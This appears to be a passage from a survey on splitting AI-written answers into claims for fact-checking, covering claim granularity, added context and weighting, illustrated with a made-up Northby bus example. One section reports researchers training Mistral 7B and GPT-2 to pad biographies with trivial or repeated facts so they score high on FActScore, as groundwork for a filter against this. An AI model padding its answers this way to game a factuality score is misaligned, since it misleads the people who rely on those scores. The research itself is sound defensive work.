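Tran, Mai and Le (2026) use grammar to decide when to stop splitting. Their tool, described in *CREDENCE*, splits any claim that joins two clauses, each with its own subject and verb, or that contains certain kinds of subordinate clause. They prove that repeated splitting under these rules must end, assuming a perfect grammatical parser. The rules deliberately leave joined nouns such as "Paris and Berlin" together, so the sentence about California and New York counts as atomic, although Metropolitansky and Larson use it as an example of a claim that isn't.

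The grammatical rule could also remove a claim from Northby's third sentence, "Ridership fell because the fare went up in January". The part after "because" is a subordinate clause of the kind the tool looks for, so the tool could split the sentence into "Ridership fell" and "The fare went up in January". Town records can confirm both, but the causal claim would be lost. The checkable share would then rise because the claim that was hardest to check was no longer counted.

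Without an agreed point at which to stop splitting, the Northby answer can have almost any share. The answer plainly implies four more claims, which are that the bus exists, it carries passengers, the town pays for it, and it charges a fare. All four are checkable, so adding them raises the share from 6 of 9 (67%) to 10 of 13 (77%). If we instead treat the whole answer as one unit and require everything in it to be checkable, the share is 0 of 1.

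### Trivial and repeated claims

Tools routinely produce such claims without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted four claims about one museum: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The first three must be true if the last is, so one statement can count four times.

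Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model could exploit this. They trained one version of the Mistral 7B model to write trivial biographies, with sentences such as "Adil Rami can move", and another to repeat easy facts in different words. They then built a filter, also called CORE, to remove such claims before scoring. These are the FActScores for the biographies:

| Biographies | Without CORE | With CORE |
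|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after the same training to write trivial claims, but 0.68% with CORE. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With fewer than ten additions, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals. These tests measure the supported share, but trivial claims, such as that a footballer can move, inflate the checkable share in the same way because they are easy to check.

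CORE treats the choice of claims as an optimization problem. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. The program looks for the selection with the largest total weight,

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

CORE never keeps two claims if one implies the other. It also limits how many of the selected claims may go beyond what the source text says. It weights each claim by how surprising it is, given a short list of things that are true of almost anyone in the data. For biographies, the list includes "is a person", "breathes" and "exists". A claim that follows from the list gets almost no weight, and CORE drops it.

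Jiang and colleagues also considered giving every claim the same weight. The program would then keep as many claims as possible, so it would tend to choose the finest split available. Weighting claims by surprise avoids this, but makes the score depend on what someone put on the list. The list for biographies also includes "is famous" and "is a star", so a biography that wrongly calls an obscure clerk a star would lose nothing for it.

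CORE largely solves the problem it was built for. According to *DnDScore* (2024), it leaves an average of 19 to 25 claims per text, whichever splitting method is used first. But the scores still depend on how the text is split. For the ordinary Mistral biographies, the scores from FActScore's own splitting method and the Russellian one differed by 0.1 points without CORE and by 1.3 points with it. The filter also changes the scores of unpadded answers. It lowered the SAFE score for ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

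CORE should work well on the padded Northby answer. "The bus carried 4,100 passengers in 2025" entails two of the added claims, that the bus exists and that it carries passengers, and other original claims entail the other two. CORE would remove all four, and the share would return to 6 of 9.

But CORE compares claims only in pairs. Claim 3, that ridership fell, follows from the two passenger counts together but from neither alone, so CORE keeps it. It keeps the cost per passenger for the same reason. Removing every claim that follows from the others taken together would drop both and make the share 4 of 7, or 57%. The share also depends on how claims are worded. If a tool writes claim 7 as "The January fare rise caused the fall in ridership", that claim entails claim 6, that the fare rose in January. CORE can then keep only one of the two, and it should keep the causal claim because it is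 more surprising. The share would then be 5 of 8, or 63%.

### Counting the details separately

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) considers how to count a claim with several details attached. Its example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". VeriScore keeps this as a single claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported. Splitting it completely could leave "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a checker might compare with a figure for the wrong year.

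TriQua stores the core statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge sees all the parts together, so it has the context, and marks any that are wrong. The score counts one unit for the core and one for each qualifier, so a claim with m qualifiers is worth m + 1 units. If only the year were wrong, the sentence about France would score 2 of 3.

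Splitting text more finely adds many units. In a set of ChatGPT biographies, TriQua found 3,565 facts, which came to 5,622 units. In a set of long answers on harder subjects, 10,032 facts came to 15,216 units. These totals include repeats, which the score is meant to exclude. For instance, a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians can produce the qualifier "played for Corinthians" twice, but the program counts it only once in the score.

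Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores for the biographies with scores based on human labels. With their main model, the full method had an average error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when they counted each fact as one unit and 8.5 when they counted qualifiers separately but left the repeats in. The full method also had the lowest error with the other four models. But the human labels came from the FActScore study, whose annotators judged short atomic facts. The lower error therefore shows only that counting qualifiers separately comes closer to FActScore's way of dividing text, which may not be the right one.

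Partial credit keeps a minor error from failing a whole claim, but it also lets a claim score well when its main point is wrong. If the judge marks only the population figure for France as wrong, the year and the exclusion still count as supported, so the false statement scores 2 of 3. Adding more supported qualifiers would raise the score further.

Counting qualifiers also tends to favor facts over judgments, because facts more often come with dates. Four of Northby's checkable claims (1, 2, 4 and 6) contain a single date. If each date counts as an extra unit, the share rises to 10 of 13, or 77%. Adding the four trivial claims gave the same share, but the dates are details that a reader might care about. Removing repeats could change the figure again, because a program might merge the "2025" for the passenger count with the "2025" for the cost, even though they date different things.

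### Weighting the claims

Another option is to weight claims unequally. The simplest way is to count words, since an answer has the same number of words however finely a tool splits it. The Northby answer has 47 words. The first two sentences are entirely checkable and contain 24 of them, or 51%. Adding everything in the third sentence except "because", the one word that expresses the causal claim, gives 32 words, or 68%. The drawback of counting words is that it gives wordy facts more weight and a short recommendation little.

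Alternatively, each sentence can have a weight of 1, shared equally among its claims. Northby's first two sentences then contribute 1 each, the third contributes a half, and the last two contribute nothing, so the share is 2.5 of 5, or 50%. This method also limits the effect of padding. Three of the four trivial claims belong to sentences that are already fully checkable, so adding them changes nothing. The fourth, that the bus charges a fare, makes the third sentence two-thirds checkable and raises the total to 53%, compared with 77% when every claim has equal weight. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how the writer divided the text into sentences.

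Neither method accounts for a claim's importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested existing scores on answers with errors in key information and found that the errors barely affected the scores. It recommends weighting claims by importance, but says it is unclear where the weights should come from.

There are at least two proposals. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This measures how common a claim is, and an unusual claim can be the most important one in an answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. It uses the ratings to choose which facts a good answer should include, but they could also serve as weights in a checkable share. After rescaling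 both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a fact is

importance = α × relevance + β × centrality,

where the user chooses α and β. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has an importance of zero, so this kind of weighting can also remove trivial claims.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and someone asks whether Northby should keep its bus. A judge might give the opinion and the recommendation 5 on both scales, the causal claim 4, and each of the six recorded facts 3. The opinion and the recommendation would then each have a weight of 1, the causal claim 0.75, and each recorded fact 0.5, so the checkable share would be 3 of 5.75, or 52%. If the judge gave each recorded fact a 2 instead, the share would be 35%.

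## What does adding missing context do to a claim?

Splitting an answer often leaves pieces that are unclear on their own. If a tool keeps the wording of the Northby answer, claims 1 to 3 are clear, because the first sentence names the bus and both years. Claims 4 to 6 become "It cost the town $61,500 in 2025", "It cost $15 a passenger" and "The fare went up in January". A reader can't check these without knowing what "it" is, whose fare rose and in which year. That leaves 3 checkable claims out of 9, or 33%. Adding the missing words brings the share back to 6 of 9, or 67%.

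Adding context can make a claim possible to look up, but it can also make the claim harder to support, because the evidence has to confirm each added detail. Suppose the town's accounts contain the line "Bus service, 2025: $61,500". Someone who knows that Northby has only one bus would accept this as proof of "It cost the town $61,500 in 2025". A strict judge might not accept it as proof of "Northby's Saturday bus cost the town $61,500 in 2025", because the accounts don't mention Saturdays.

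### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

The standard definition of this step, decontextualization, comes from Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, who worked with sentences from Wikipedia. Let s be a sentence and c the sentences before it. A rewritten sentence s′ is valid if

1. a reader can interpret s′ without any context, and
2. s′ without context has the same truth-conditional meaning as s has after c.

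A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. In one example, an article about Croatia at the World Cup contains the sentence "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". To supply the missing context, the rewrite replaces "Their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

The definition excludes implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating it. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, replying with the sentence about the 2018 final implies "no". A valid rewrite has to keep what the sentence says about the final, but not the implied "no", even though that answers the person's question.

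Choi and colleagues also assume that the reader shares the writer's time and place, so "thus far" can stay as it is. This is reasonable for someone reading on the same day, but a fact-checker who sees the claim years later also needs a date.

Their annotators used six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | "It" becomes "Northby's Saturday bus" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
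| Remove a linking word | "Therefore" or "For instance" disappears |
| Add a modifier to a noun | "The fare" becomes "The fare on Northby's Saturday bus" |
| Add a phrase that applies to the whole sentence | "At the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" goes after a film's prize |
| Add background | "An English naturalist and biologist" goes after Charles Darwin's name |

Background is optional, since the sentence makes sense without it. It appeared in about 10% of the 200 examples the researchers examined by hand. It helps a reader but gives a fact-checker more to check, because a claim about Darwin's view of emotions now also includes his nationality. Removing linking words was rarer, at 3.5%. Removing "Therefore" from the start of a sentence turns it into a free-standing statement and loses its connection to the reasons for it.

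Some sentences depend so heavily on the text before them that small edits can't make them stand alone. Annotators judged that 9% of the 11,290 training sentences were like this, while 60% needed edits and 31% could already stand alone. In a pilot study, news and fiction were much harder to work with than Wikipedia.

Annotators often disagreed about what to add. Agreement on whether a sentence could stand alone after editing was 0.30 among paid annotators and 0.51 among the researchers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about a third of edits matched an edit by another annotator. One person added "a reality competition television series" to a sentence about a baking contest, and another left it out. Both versions meet the definition, but the longer one adds a fact, so how much information a claim contains depends partly on who rewrites it.

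### As little context as possible

The definition gives no way to choose between a short valid rewrite and a long one. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes a rule for this. Its main example is a statement, in a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Changing "She" to "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because evidence about someone else with that name can make the statement look true. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves the problem. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but few documents about her mention all these details.

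To state the rule formally, let r be a model's response to a prompt x, and let I(c | x, r) be the meaning of a claim c in that setting. A rewrite m has to satisfy two criteria:

- **Decontextuality:** m, read alone, has the meaning I(c | x, r).
- **Minimality:** of all the rewrites that meet the first criterion, m is the one with the largest |E(m)|.

E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m, and |E(m)| is the number of documents in it. E(m) is part of a larger set, E*, of all documents that would support the claim for a reader who already knew exactly which people and things it was about. Gunjal and Durrett call a rewrite that meets both criteria a molecular fact.

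Suppose Northby also runs a weekday bus, and the budget, the council minutes and a newspaper all give the cost of the Saturday one. "Northby's bus cost the town $61,500 in 2025" fails the first criterion because it could mean either bus. "Northby's Saturday bus cost the town $61,500 in 2025" is the molecular version. It passes the first criterion, and all three sources support it, so |E(m)| is 3. Adding "which carried 4,100 passengers" would lower |E(m)| to 1 if only the newspaper gives that number.

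Nobody can count all the documents that support a claim, so minimality is more a guide than a procedure. It also doesn't help with false claims. If the footballer never won a medal, no accurate document supports the claim, so E* is empty and every rewrite scores zero. A checker then has to guess which details documents about her would usually mention.

Gunjal and Durrett use two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, they ask for the claim's main subject and whether the model can identify several people or things with that name. If it can, it also gives a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. In the second, they ask the model to add that detail to the claim, using the original response as context. For example, the model adds a detail for the name Charles Osgood but not for Julius Robert Oppenheimer.

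### When an added detail makes a claim fail

Gunjal and Durrett tested the drawbacks of adding context to claims by producing evidence that lacked exactly one added detail. They first added context to 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, using SAFE's prompt, which strictly limits what the model may add, and a simpler, looser prompt.

The researchers then used an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, to find rewrites that had added a second fact from the same answer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, which added the fact that the album was a compilation. A language model wrote an article that included the answer's other facts but left that one out. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewrite, the researchers counted a flip.

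Adding context flipped 3.94% of the claims from supported to unsupported with SAFE's prompt and 13.42% with the simpler prompt. Some of these additions were necessary, such as putting "In the US" before a claim that all taxes are due by April 15. After reading the flipped claims, the researchers judged the added context excessive in 43.8% of SAFE's cases and 72.5% of the simpler prompt's. Those cases were about 14 claims (1.7% of the total) with SAFE's prompt and about 78 (9.6%) with the simpler one.

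These rates measure how vulnerable the claims are. They don't show how often claims fail in practice, since real articles don't leave out a detail on purpose. But small rates add up over a long answer. The two rates average about 6%, and if each of 15 claims independently had that chance of this problem, about 60% of answers would contain at least one affected claim. The real figure would probably be lower, because claims from the same answer tend to share added details and fail together.

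The looser prompt has stayed in use. *DecMetrics* (2025), which scores how well claims are split, applies the prompt to claims after splitting them, then uses VeriScore to judge whether they are verifiable.

Evidence can also lack context, as the line in Northby's accounts does. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), rewriting sentences from fact-checking articles so that they stand alone made them easier for a search system to find. If the entry in the town's accounts means Saturday, adding "Saturday" to it would fix the mismatch just as well as removing the word from the claim.

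### People who share a name

A claim can also have too little context. Gunjal and Durrett tested this with 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. They checked each claim against a set of Wikipedia pages about people with that name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

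| Method | All claims correct | Supported claims correct | Unsupported claims correct | Average words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Simpler prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every method of adding context did better than leaving the claims unedited. The simpler prompt had the best overall result, and the molecular method was best at catching unsupported claims, but only by a small margin. The percentages are consistent with a set of 116 unsupported claims, of which the molecular method caught 45, the simpler prompt caught 39, and checking the unedited claims caught 26. Even the molecular method accepted the other 71.

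The researchers' case for the molecular method rests more on a hand check of 25 claims. They found 13 of its rewrites minimal, 6 overloaded and 6 still ambiguous. The simpler prompt produced 4 minimal rewrites, 14 overloaded and 7 ambiguous. SAFE's prompt produced 6 minimal rewrites and none that were overloaded, but 19 were still ambiguous. It adds very little, which explains both its good result in the first experiment and its poor one here. With only 25 claims, judging two of them differently could move any of these shares by 8 percentage points.

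### Does the missing context change the verdict?

Metropolitansky and Larson object to asking people whether a claim has enough context, because they consider such judgments subjective and a poor guide to what happens when a system checks the claim. In one of their examples, the claim is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. A careful reader would complain that the claim doesn't name the court, but a search engine would still find the right one because only one court fits.

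In another example, the extracted claim looks fine but is missing context. The original sentence describes a podcast about electric vehicles on which Jane Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A tool extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although nothing it found contradicts the original sentence.

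One proposal is that missing context matters only if restoring it changes the verdict. For a claim C, a model writes C_max, a version with as much context as the question and surrounding sentences allow. In the podcast example, C_max would specify the episode and its subject. C_max must entail C, so if C_max is true, C must be true too. The system searches for evidence separately for each version, producing E_C for C and E_max for C_max. It then checks whether E_C supports C, whether E_max supports C_max and, if C has support, whether E_C also supports C_max.

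There are seven possible outcomes. The percentages below are for Claimify's claims with Google Search:

| Outcome | What happened | Share | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C already has all its context | 16.3% | Yes |
| 2 | Each version has support, and E_C supports both | 47.6% | Yes |
| 3 | Each version has support, but E_C does not support C_max | 7.9% | No |
| 4 | E_C supports both versions, but E_max does not support C_max | 5.8% | Yes |
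| 5 | C has support, and C_max has none | 6.5% | No |
| 6 | C has no support, and C_max does | 5.0% | No |
| 7 | Neither has support | 10.8% | Yes |

John Smith's claim would be outcome 6. Outcome 3 gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a source calls a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and a tool reduces this to the claim that people have described Miller as an architect. A search might confirm that claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

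Across four tools and two search engines, 78% to 81% of outcomes were desirable. Claimify led the other tools by about two percentage points with Google and by one or two with Bing, where its lead over VeriScore could have been due to chance. Claimify may also have had easier material, since it discards sentences that it can't disambiguate and the other tools don't.

"Desirable" means only that the missing context did no harm. Outcome 7 counts as desirable even though neither version has support.

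The same percentages show that the supported share falls if a checker replaces every C with C_max, which adds all the available context. Claims lose support in outcomes 4 and 5 and gain it in outcome 6. For Claimify with Google, 12.3% of claims lose support and 5.0% gain it, a net fall of 7.3 points. For the other combinations of tool and search engine, the net fall is between 7.4 and 10.3 points.

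Part of this fall comes from a rule the researchers added to the judge's prompt, which makes a statement unsupported if any part of it lacks support. Some of it may come from bad versions of C_max. The researchers reviewed 80 outputs and found problems in four. In three of these, the model had added outside information, such as a description of how conventional cars work.

Metropolitansky and Larson make a similar complaint about Molecular Facts. Its first prompt relies on the model's own memory to decide whether a name is ambiguous, and its second requires the model to resolve the ambiguity, even if the text doesn't contain the information needed. They argue that this risks adding false details. It could also miss a real ambiguity. If two towns are called Northby and the model has information about only one, it won't specify which one the text means. Memory can still help, because an answer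 that mentions Ann Jansson usually won't indicate that two people have that name. That information has to come from outside the answer, and a search could provide it more reliably than the model's memory.

### Before splitting or after?

The results so far seem to contradict each other. Context improved accuracy for people who share a name, but reduced support when Metropolitansky and Larson added as much as they could. A third comparison helps to explain this. *DnDScore*, by three of the researchers who had compared splitting methods, examined how splitting and adding context affect each other. It scored the same biographies in several ways:

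| Procedure | Supported share |
|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% |
| Split, then add context | 46.0% |
| Add context, then split | 44.6% |
| Add context, then split, and show the context to the verifier | 61.5% |

Here, adding context after splitting raised the supported share by 13 points. The results probably differ because these claims began as bare fragments, many of which a verifier couldn't interpret. The tools that Metropolitansky and Larson tested had already filled in most of the missing references, so C_max mainly added details that the claims didn't need. Adding context tends to help for the first few words and then hurt, although the two studies used different texts and judges.

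Changing the order of the steps made a difference of only 1.4 points, while showing the context to the verifier added 16.9 points. In this last procedure, the verifier uses the added context only to understand the short claim it is judging, and doesn't have to find evidence for the context too. We can't tell from the four scores alone which procedure is the most accurate, because a verifier that is too lenient would also produce a high score.

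All of these figures are shares of claims that were found to be supported, and the biographies were equally true throughout. The figures relate to checkability only through the reasons claims fail, and the label "unsupported" covers two different reasons. A verifier may reject "He joined the band that year" because it's unclear who "he" is. That claim wasn't checkable as written, and adding context makes it checkable. A verifier may also reject a longer version because no document mentions one of the added details. In that case, the original claim was already checkable, and the rewrite made it harder to confirm.

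The checkable share depends on when a tool decides which claims are checkable. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure that makes this decision last. A model splits each sentence into claims, resolves vague references, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds context such as presuppositions. It then checks that each claim is verifiable. In the Northby example, a tool that decided right after splitting could reject "The fare went up in January" as too vague, while a tool that waited until the claim was complete would accept it. The first tool would give the share of 3 of 9 from the start of the section, and the second would give 6 of 9.

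Adding context before deciding whether a claim can be checked can make an opinion look factual. *ContextClaim* (2026) tests a method that gives a model Wikipedia background on the people and things in a claim before the model decides whether the claim is verifiable. Of the claims the model wrongly called verifiable, 27% were opinions or calls to action that mentioned real entities. A model could make the same mistake with "The town should end it" after reading about Northby's population and council.

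Adding context before splitting can even put a checkable claim into a sentence that had none. The last two sentences of the Northby answer become "Northby's Saturday bus service is a poor use of public money" and "Northby should end its Saturday bus service". Both now imply that Northby has a Saturday bus. If a tool extracts that claim from all five sentences, the checkable share of claims rises from 6 of 9 (67%) to 11 of 14 (79%). The share of sentences with at least one checkable claim rises from 60% to 100%. Removing duplicates would eliminate four of the five extra claims, but the sentence-level figure would still be wrong.

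### Which part of the claim is the judge judging?

When added context makes a claim longer, the evidence may confirm only part of it. For example, it may confirm that the service cost $61,500 but not that it ran on Saturdays, and the verifier must then decide whether to accept the claim. *DnDScore* shows the verifier the context but asks only about the short claim. The rule that Metropolitansky and Larson added requires the evidence to confirm every part.

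How a judge treats added context matters most when several claims repeat it. Suppose that Northby's bus runs on Sundays, but a tool has written "Northby's Saturday bus" into each of an answer's six checkable claims. All the answer's other facts are right. A judge who requires every detail to be correct rejects all six claims because of the word "Saturday", so the supported share is 0 of 9. A judge who looks only at what each claim was meant to report accepts all six, so the share is 6 of 9, or 67%.

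Neither result describes the answer well, because the first counts one mistake six times and the second doesn't count it. Listing "The bus runs on Saturdays" as a separate claim and judging the others without it gives 6 of 10, or 60%. The checkable share hardly changes. It is 6 of 9 with either judge and 7 of 10 with the extra claim, which can be checked against a timetable.

Claimify puts material it has inferred from the question or the surrounding sentences in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Metropolitansky and Larson note that inferred content is less reliable than what the sentence states explicitly, and the brackets make it easy to find. A judge could use them to report separately on the statement and the additions, but this separation is lost if the judge treats the whole line as a single claim.

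### Context from an unchecked answer

The added context usually comes from the same answer being checked, so it hasn't been verified either. False context can make a true claim fail the check, as in an example *DnDScore* gives from a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. Showing the context to the verifier prevents some of these failures, but a verifier that assumes the context is true may miss a mistake.

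Some systems check that the rewriting model has not made anything up. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt to check whether each claim contains only information from the question, the context or the original sentence. This doesn't catch errors in the answer itself, because a false detail copied from the answer still passes.

Adding context to a claim sometimes introduces information that wasn't in the source text. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the two most common problems in claims that didn't follow from their source text were outside knowledge and bad inferences. One tool turned a mention of the Curiosity rover into a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover". The addition is correct, but it wasn't in the answer, so a checker would credit the answer with information that came from the rewriting model. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore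 produced the most self-contained claims of the three tools they compared, but sometimes did so by adding information that wasn't in the text.

Even replacing pronouns can introduce errors. In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) tested a program that replaces each pronoun with the name it seems to refer to before their tool looks for false statements. The tool's score rose by 1.2 to 3.1 points on three of six tests and changed by less than a point in either direction on the other three. The step helped when a false statement depended on an earlier sentence. When sentences already contained the names, it helped less, and a wrong replacement could add an error. Rykov and colleagues therefore made it optional.

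Adding missing context can easily put a guess into a claim. The answer says Northby's fare rose in January but doesn't give the year. A model would probably add "2025", because the answer attributes a fall in ridership between 2024 and 2025 to the fare rise. The date would then depend on claim 7, the causal claim that the town's records can't settle. If the fare rose in January 2024, the rewrite would turn a true statement into a false one. A tool that discards ambiguous sentences, as Claimify does when it predicts that readers would disagree about the meaning, would drop the third sentence along with claims 6 and 7. The checkable share would then be 5 of 7 (71%) if the discarded claims are excluded from the total, or 5 of 9 (56%) if they are included.

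## Is there a right size for a checkable claim?

The Northby answer has no single correct checkable share, so we can't use the share to decide how large a claim should be. A better test is to see which size of claim helps a judge catch the most false statements. Researchers have run this test in several ways and got conflicting results.

### What small claims are good for

Small claims help a judge locate a mistake. If the town's accounts list the cost of the bus as $71,500, a judge with the list of nine claims can reject claims 4 and 5, on the cost and the cost per passenger, and still accept the passenger counts. A judge who treats the whole answer as one claim can only report that something in it is wrong.

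Splitting also makes it easier to catch a false part of a claim when the other parts are true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that the model wrongly accepted some multi-part statements because it treated each as one unit and relied on partial evidence. Tran and colleagues give an example with two claims about the gene variant APOE4. Both correctly describe two of its effects on lab-grown neurons. One then correctly adds that the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, while the other wrongly adds that the variant causes this degeneration. Their judge accepted both claims whole, but rejected only the false part after each claim was split into three.

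Splitting seems to help most with claims that are partly right. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real-world claims about numbers, it helped most when the evidence conflicted, apparently because separate questions about each part led to better evidence.

### Claims that depend on each other

But splitting can lose the link between two claims, such as the "because" in Northby's third sentence. Medical answers are full of such links, and *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when the links are kept intact.

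Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing regrouped 5,755 atomic claims that physicians had labeled as true or false in an earlier study. The claims came from 276 AI-written answers. About half the answers were to short consumer questions, such as whether it is safe to take NyQuil with Benadryl. The others were to exam-style cases that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. For each claim, the annotators asked whether someone who read only that claim could check it. If not, they merged it with the claims that supplied the missing information. This produced 2,524 "snippets", or groups of related clauses smaller than a whole answer. Of these, 1,554 were merged from several claims and 970 were single claims.

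The annotators assigned each snippet to one of six patterns. The last two columns show how well GPT-5.4 found the false units, first as atoms and then as snippets:

| Pattern | Snippets | Merge? | Score for atoms | Score for snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of features or factors | 1,008 | Yes | 0.293 | 0.353 |
| Chain of causes or conditions | 225 | Yes | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| Conclusion with its premises | 321 | Yes | 0.391 | 0.442 |
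| Standalone fact | 617 | No | 0.303 | 0.384 |
| Change of topic | 39 | No | 0.211 | 0.143 |
| Separate facts about one subject | 314 | No | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| All | 2,524 | | 0.359 | 0.427 |

A reader can't check the conclusion "Option B is the correct answer" without the sentence before it. But a reader who sees only the claim that a platelet count of 119,000 is normal can find out that it is false, because the normal range starts at 150,000.

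The score is F1 for false claims, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's "false" verdicts that are right with the share of false claims it catches. A judge with 43% on both would score 0.43, so even the better result here is poor. GPT-5.4 judged each unit by itself, without searching for evidence. The gap is wider in another comparison in the same paper, which set the model to high reasoning effort. Atoms scored 0.321 there, and snippets scored 0.431.

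### Grouping or clearer wording?

Standalone facts gained 0.081, almost as much as causal chains, although nobody had merged them with anything. This is probably because the annotators also rewrote each snippet so that it made sense on its own.

To separate the effect of adding context from the effect of grouping, Iqbal and colleagues rewrote each atom in the same way but without merging it, an approach close to Gunjal and Durrett's molecular facts. For claims that stayed single, this raised the score from 0.365 to 0.449, compared with 0.454 for the finished snippets, so adding context recovered 94% of the gain. For claims that the annotators had merged, it raised the score only from 0.273 to 0.306, compared with 0.399 for the snippets, so adding context recovered 26%. Iqbal and colleagues attribute the other 74% to grouping. They left out 382 atoms because the rewriting had added so much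 context that it effectively recreated the merge.

The control keeps the wording the same, but merging also changes the share of units that are false, because one false clause can make a whole snippet false. Physicians had marked 6.5% of the atoms in the consumer answers and 10% of those in the patient cases as false, but 13.6% of the snippets were false. F1 for false claims tends to rise when false claims are more common, even if the judge is no better at spotting them.

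The higher share of false units could account for much of the gain. Suppose 8.5% of the atoms are false and a judge catches half of them. To score 0.359, it must also wrongly reject about 12% of the true atoms. If those two rates stayed the same but 13.6% of the units were false, the judge would score 0.44, slightly above the 0.427 that GPT-5.4 got with snippets. This makes the 74% hard to interpret, though grouping may still help, since the judge's real rates may have changed too.

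The annotators also had an advantage over an automatic tool because they could see the physicians' labels while grouping claims and were instructed to keep an isolated false claim apart from its true neighbors. GPT-5.4 still did about as well with snippets made by a program, scoring 0.429. But that test left out the roughly 12% of snippets that mixed true and false claims, where small claims should help most. Labeling the mixed snippets in other ways rarely changed whether atoms or snippets performed better.

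### Where the gain disappears

Grouping helps little on short texts. With automatic snippets, GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 on the medical answers, which had a median length of 244 words. It gained 0.026 on MedHallu, where the median was 29 words, and nothing on HealthFC, where the median was 11. Length may not be the only reason, because the medical answers are also the only texts that Iqbal and colleagues scored unit by unit. MedHallu and HealthFC have one label for each whole item, so merging can't make false items more common there.

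Weaker judges also had trouble with automatic snippets. Iqbal and colleagues tested six models, and all did better with human-made snippets than with atoms, but four did worse with automatic ones. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.316 to 0.235. When the researchers tried six models as snippet-makers with six models as judges, all the statistically significant gains came with GPT-5.4 as the judge and all the significant losses with Llama-3.3-70B.

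Showing the judge the question and the full answer helped more than grouping did. It raised GPT-5.4's scores for atoms from 0.30–0.36 to 0.47–0.49 across the three parts of the data. Snippets then did no better than atoms on two parts and led by 0.034 on the third. With GPT-4o as the judge, atoms beat snippets on all three. Claim size matters much less when the judge can look up missing context in the answer.

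Judging the automatic snippets cost 54% less than judging the atoms because there were fewer of them. But making the snippets took an extra step for each answer. The whole process cost 19.1% more than using atoms when GPT-5.4 did that step, and 34.1% less when GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, did it.

### Splitting can help or hurt

Tran and colleagues got much better results from splitting. They used versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to split claims and to judge them. These are the percentages of verdicts that were correct:

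| Dataset | No splitting | Tran and colleagues' method | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Tran and colleagues' own method improved accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points, while FActScore-style splitting lowered it on three. They attribute the drops to splits that are too fine or lose details. In one case, a claim about "1,000 years" lost the number.

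The largest gain, on SciFact, needs some caution. The test set had 64 true claims and 124 false ones, so a judge that labeled every claim false would be right 66% of the time, well above the 54.1% without splitting. Only 12% of the claims joined two or more assertions with a conjunction, so splitting those alone could add at most 12 points.

Much of the gain may come from how the method combines its verdicts on the parts of each claim. The paper describes one rule that follows the majority of the parts and a stricter one that counts the whole claim as false if any part is false. The APOE4 example works only with the stricter rule, because two of the false claim's three parts are true. That rule also makes a judge reject more claims as the number of parts grows, which helps when most of the claims are false.

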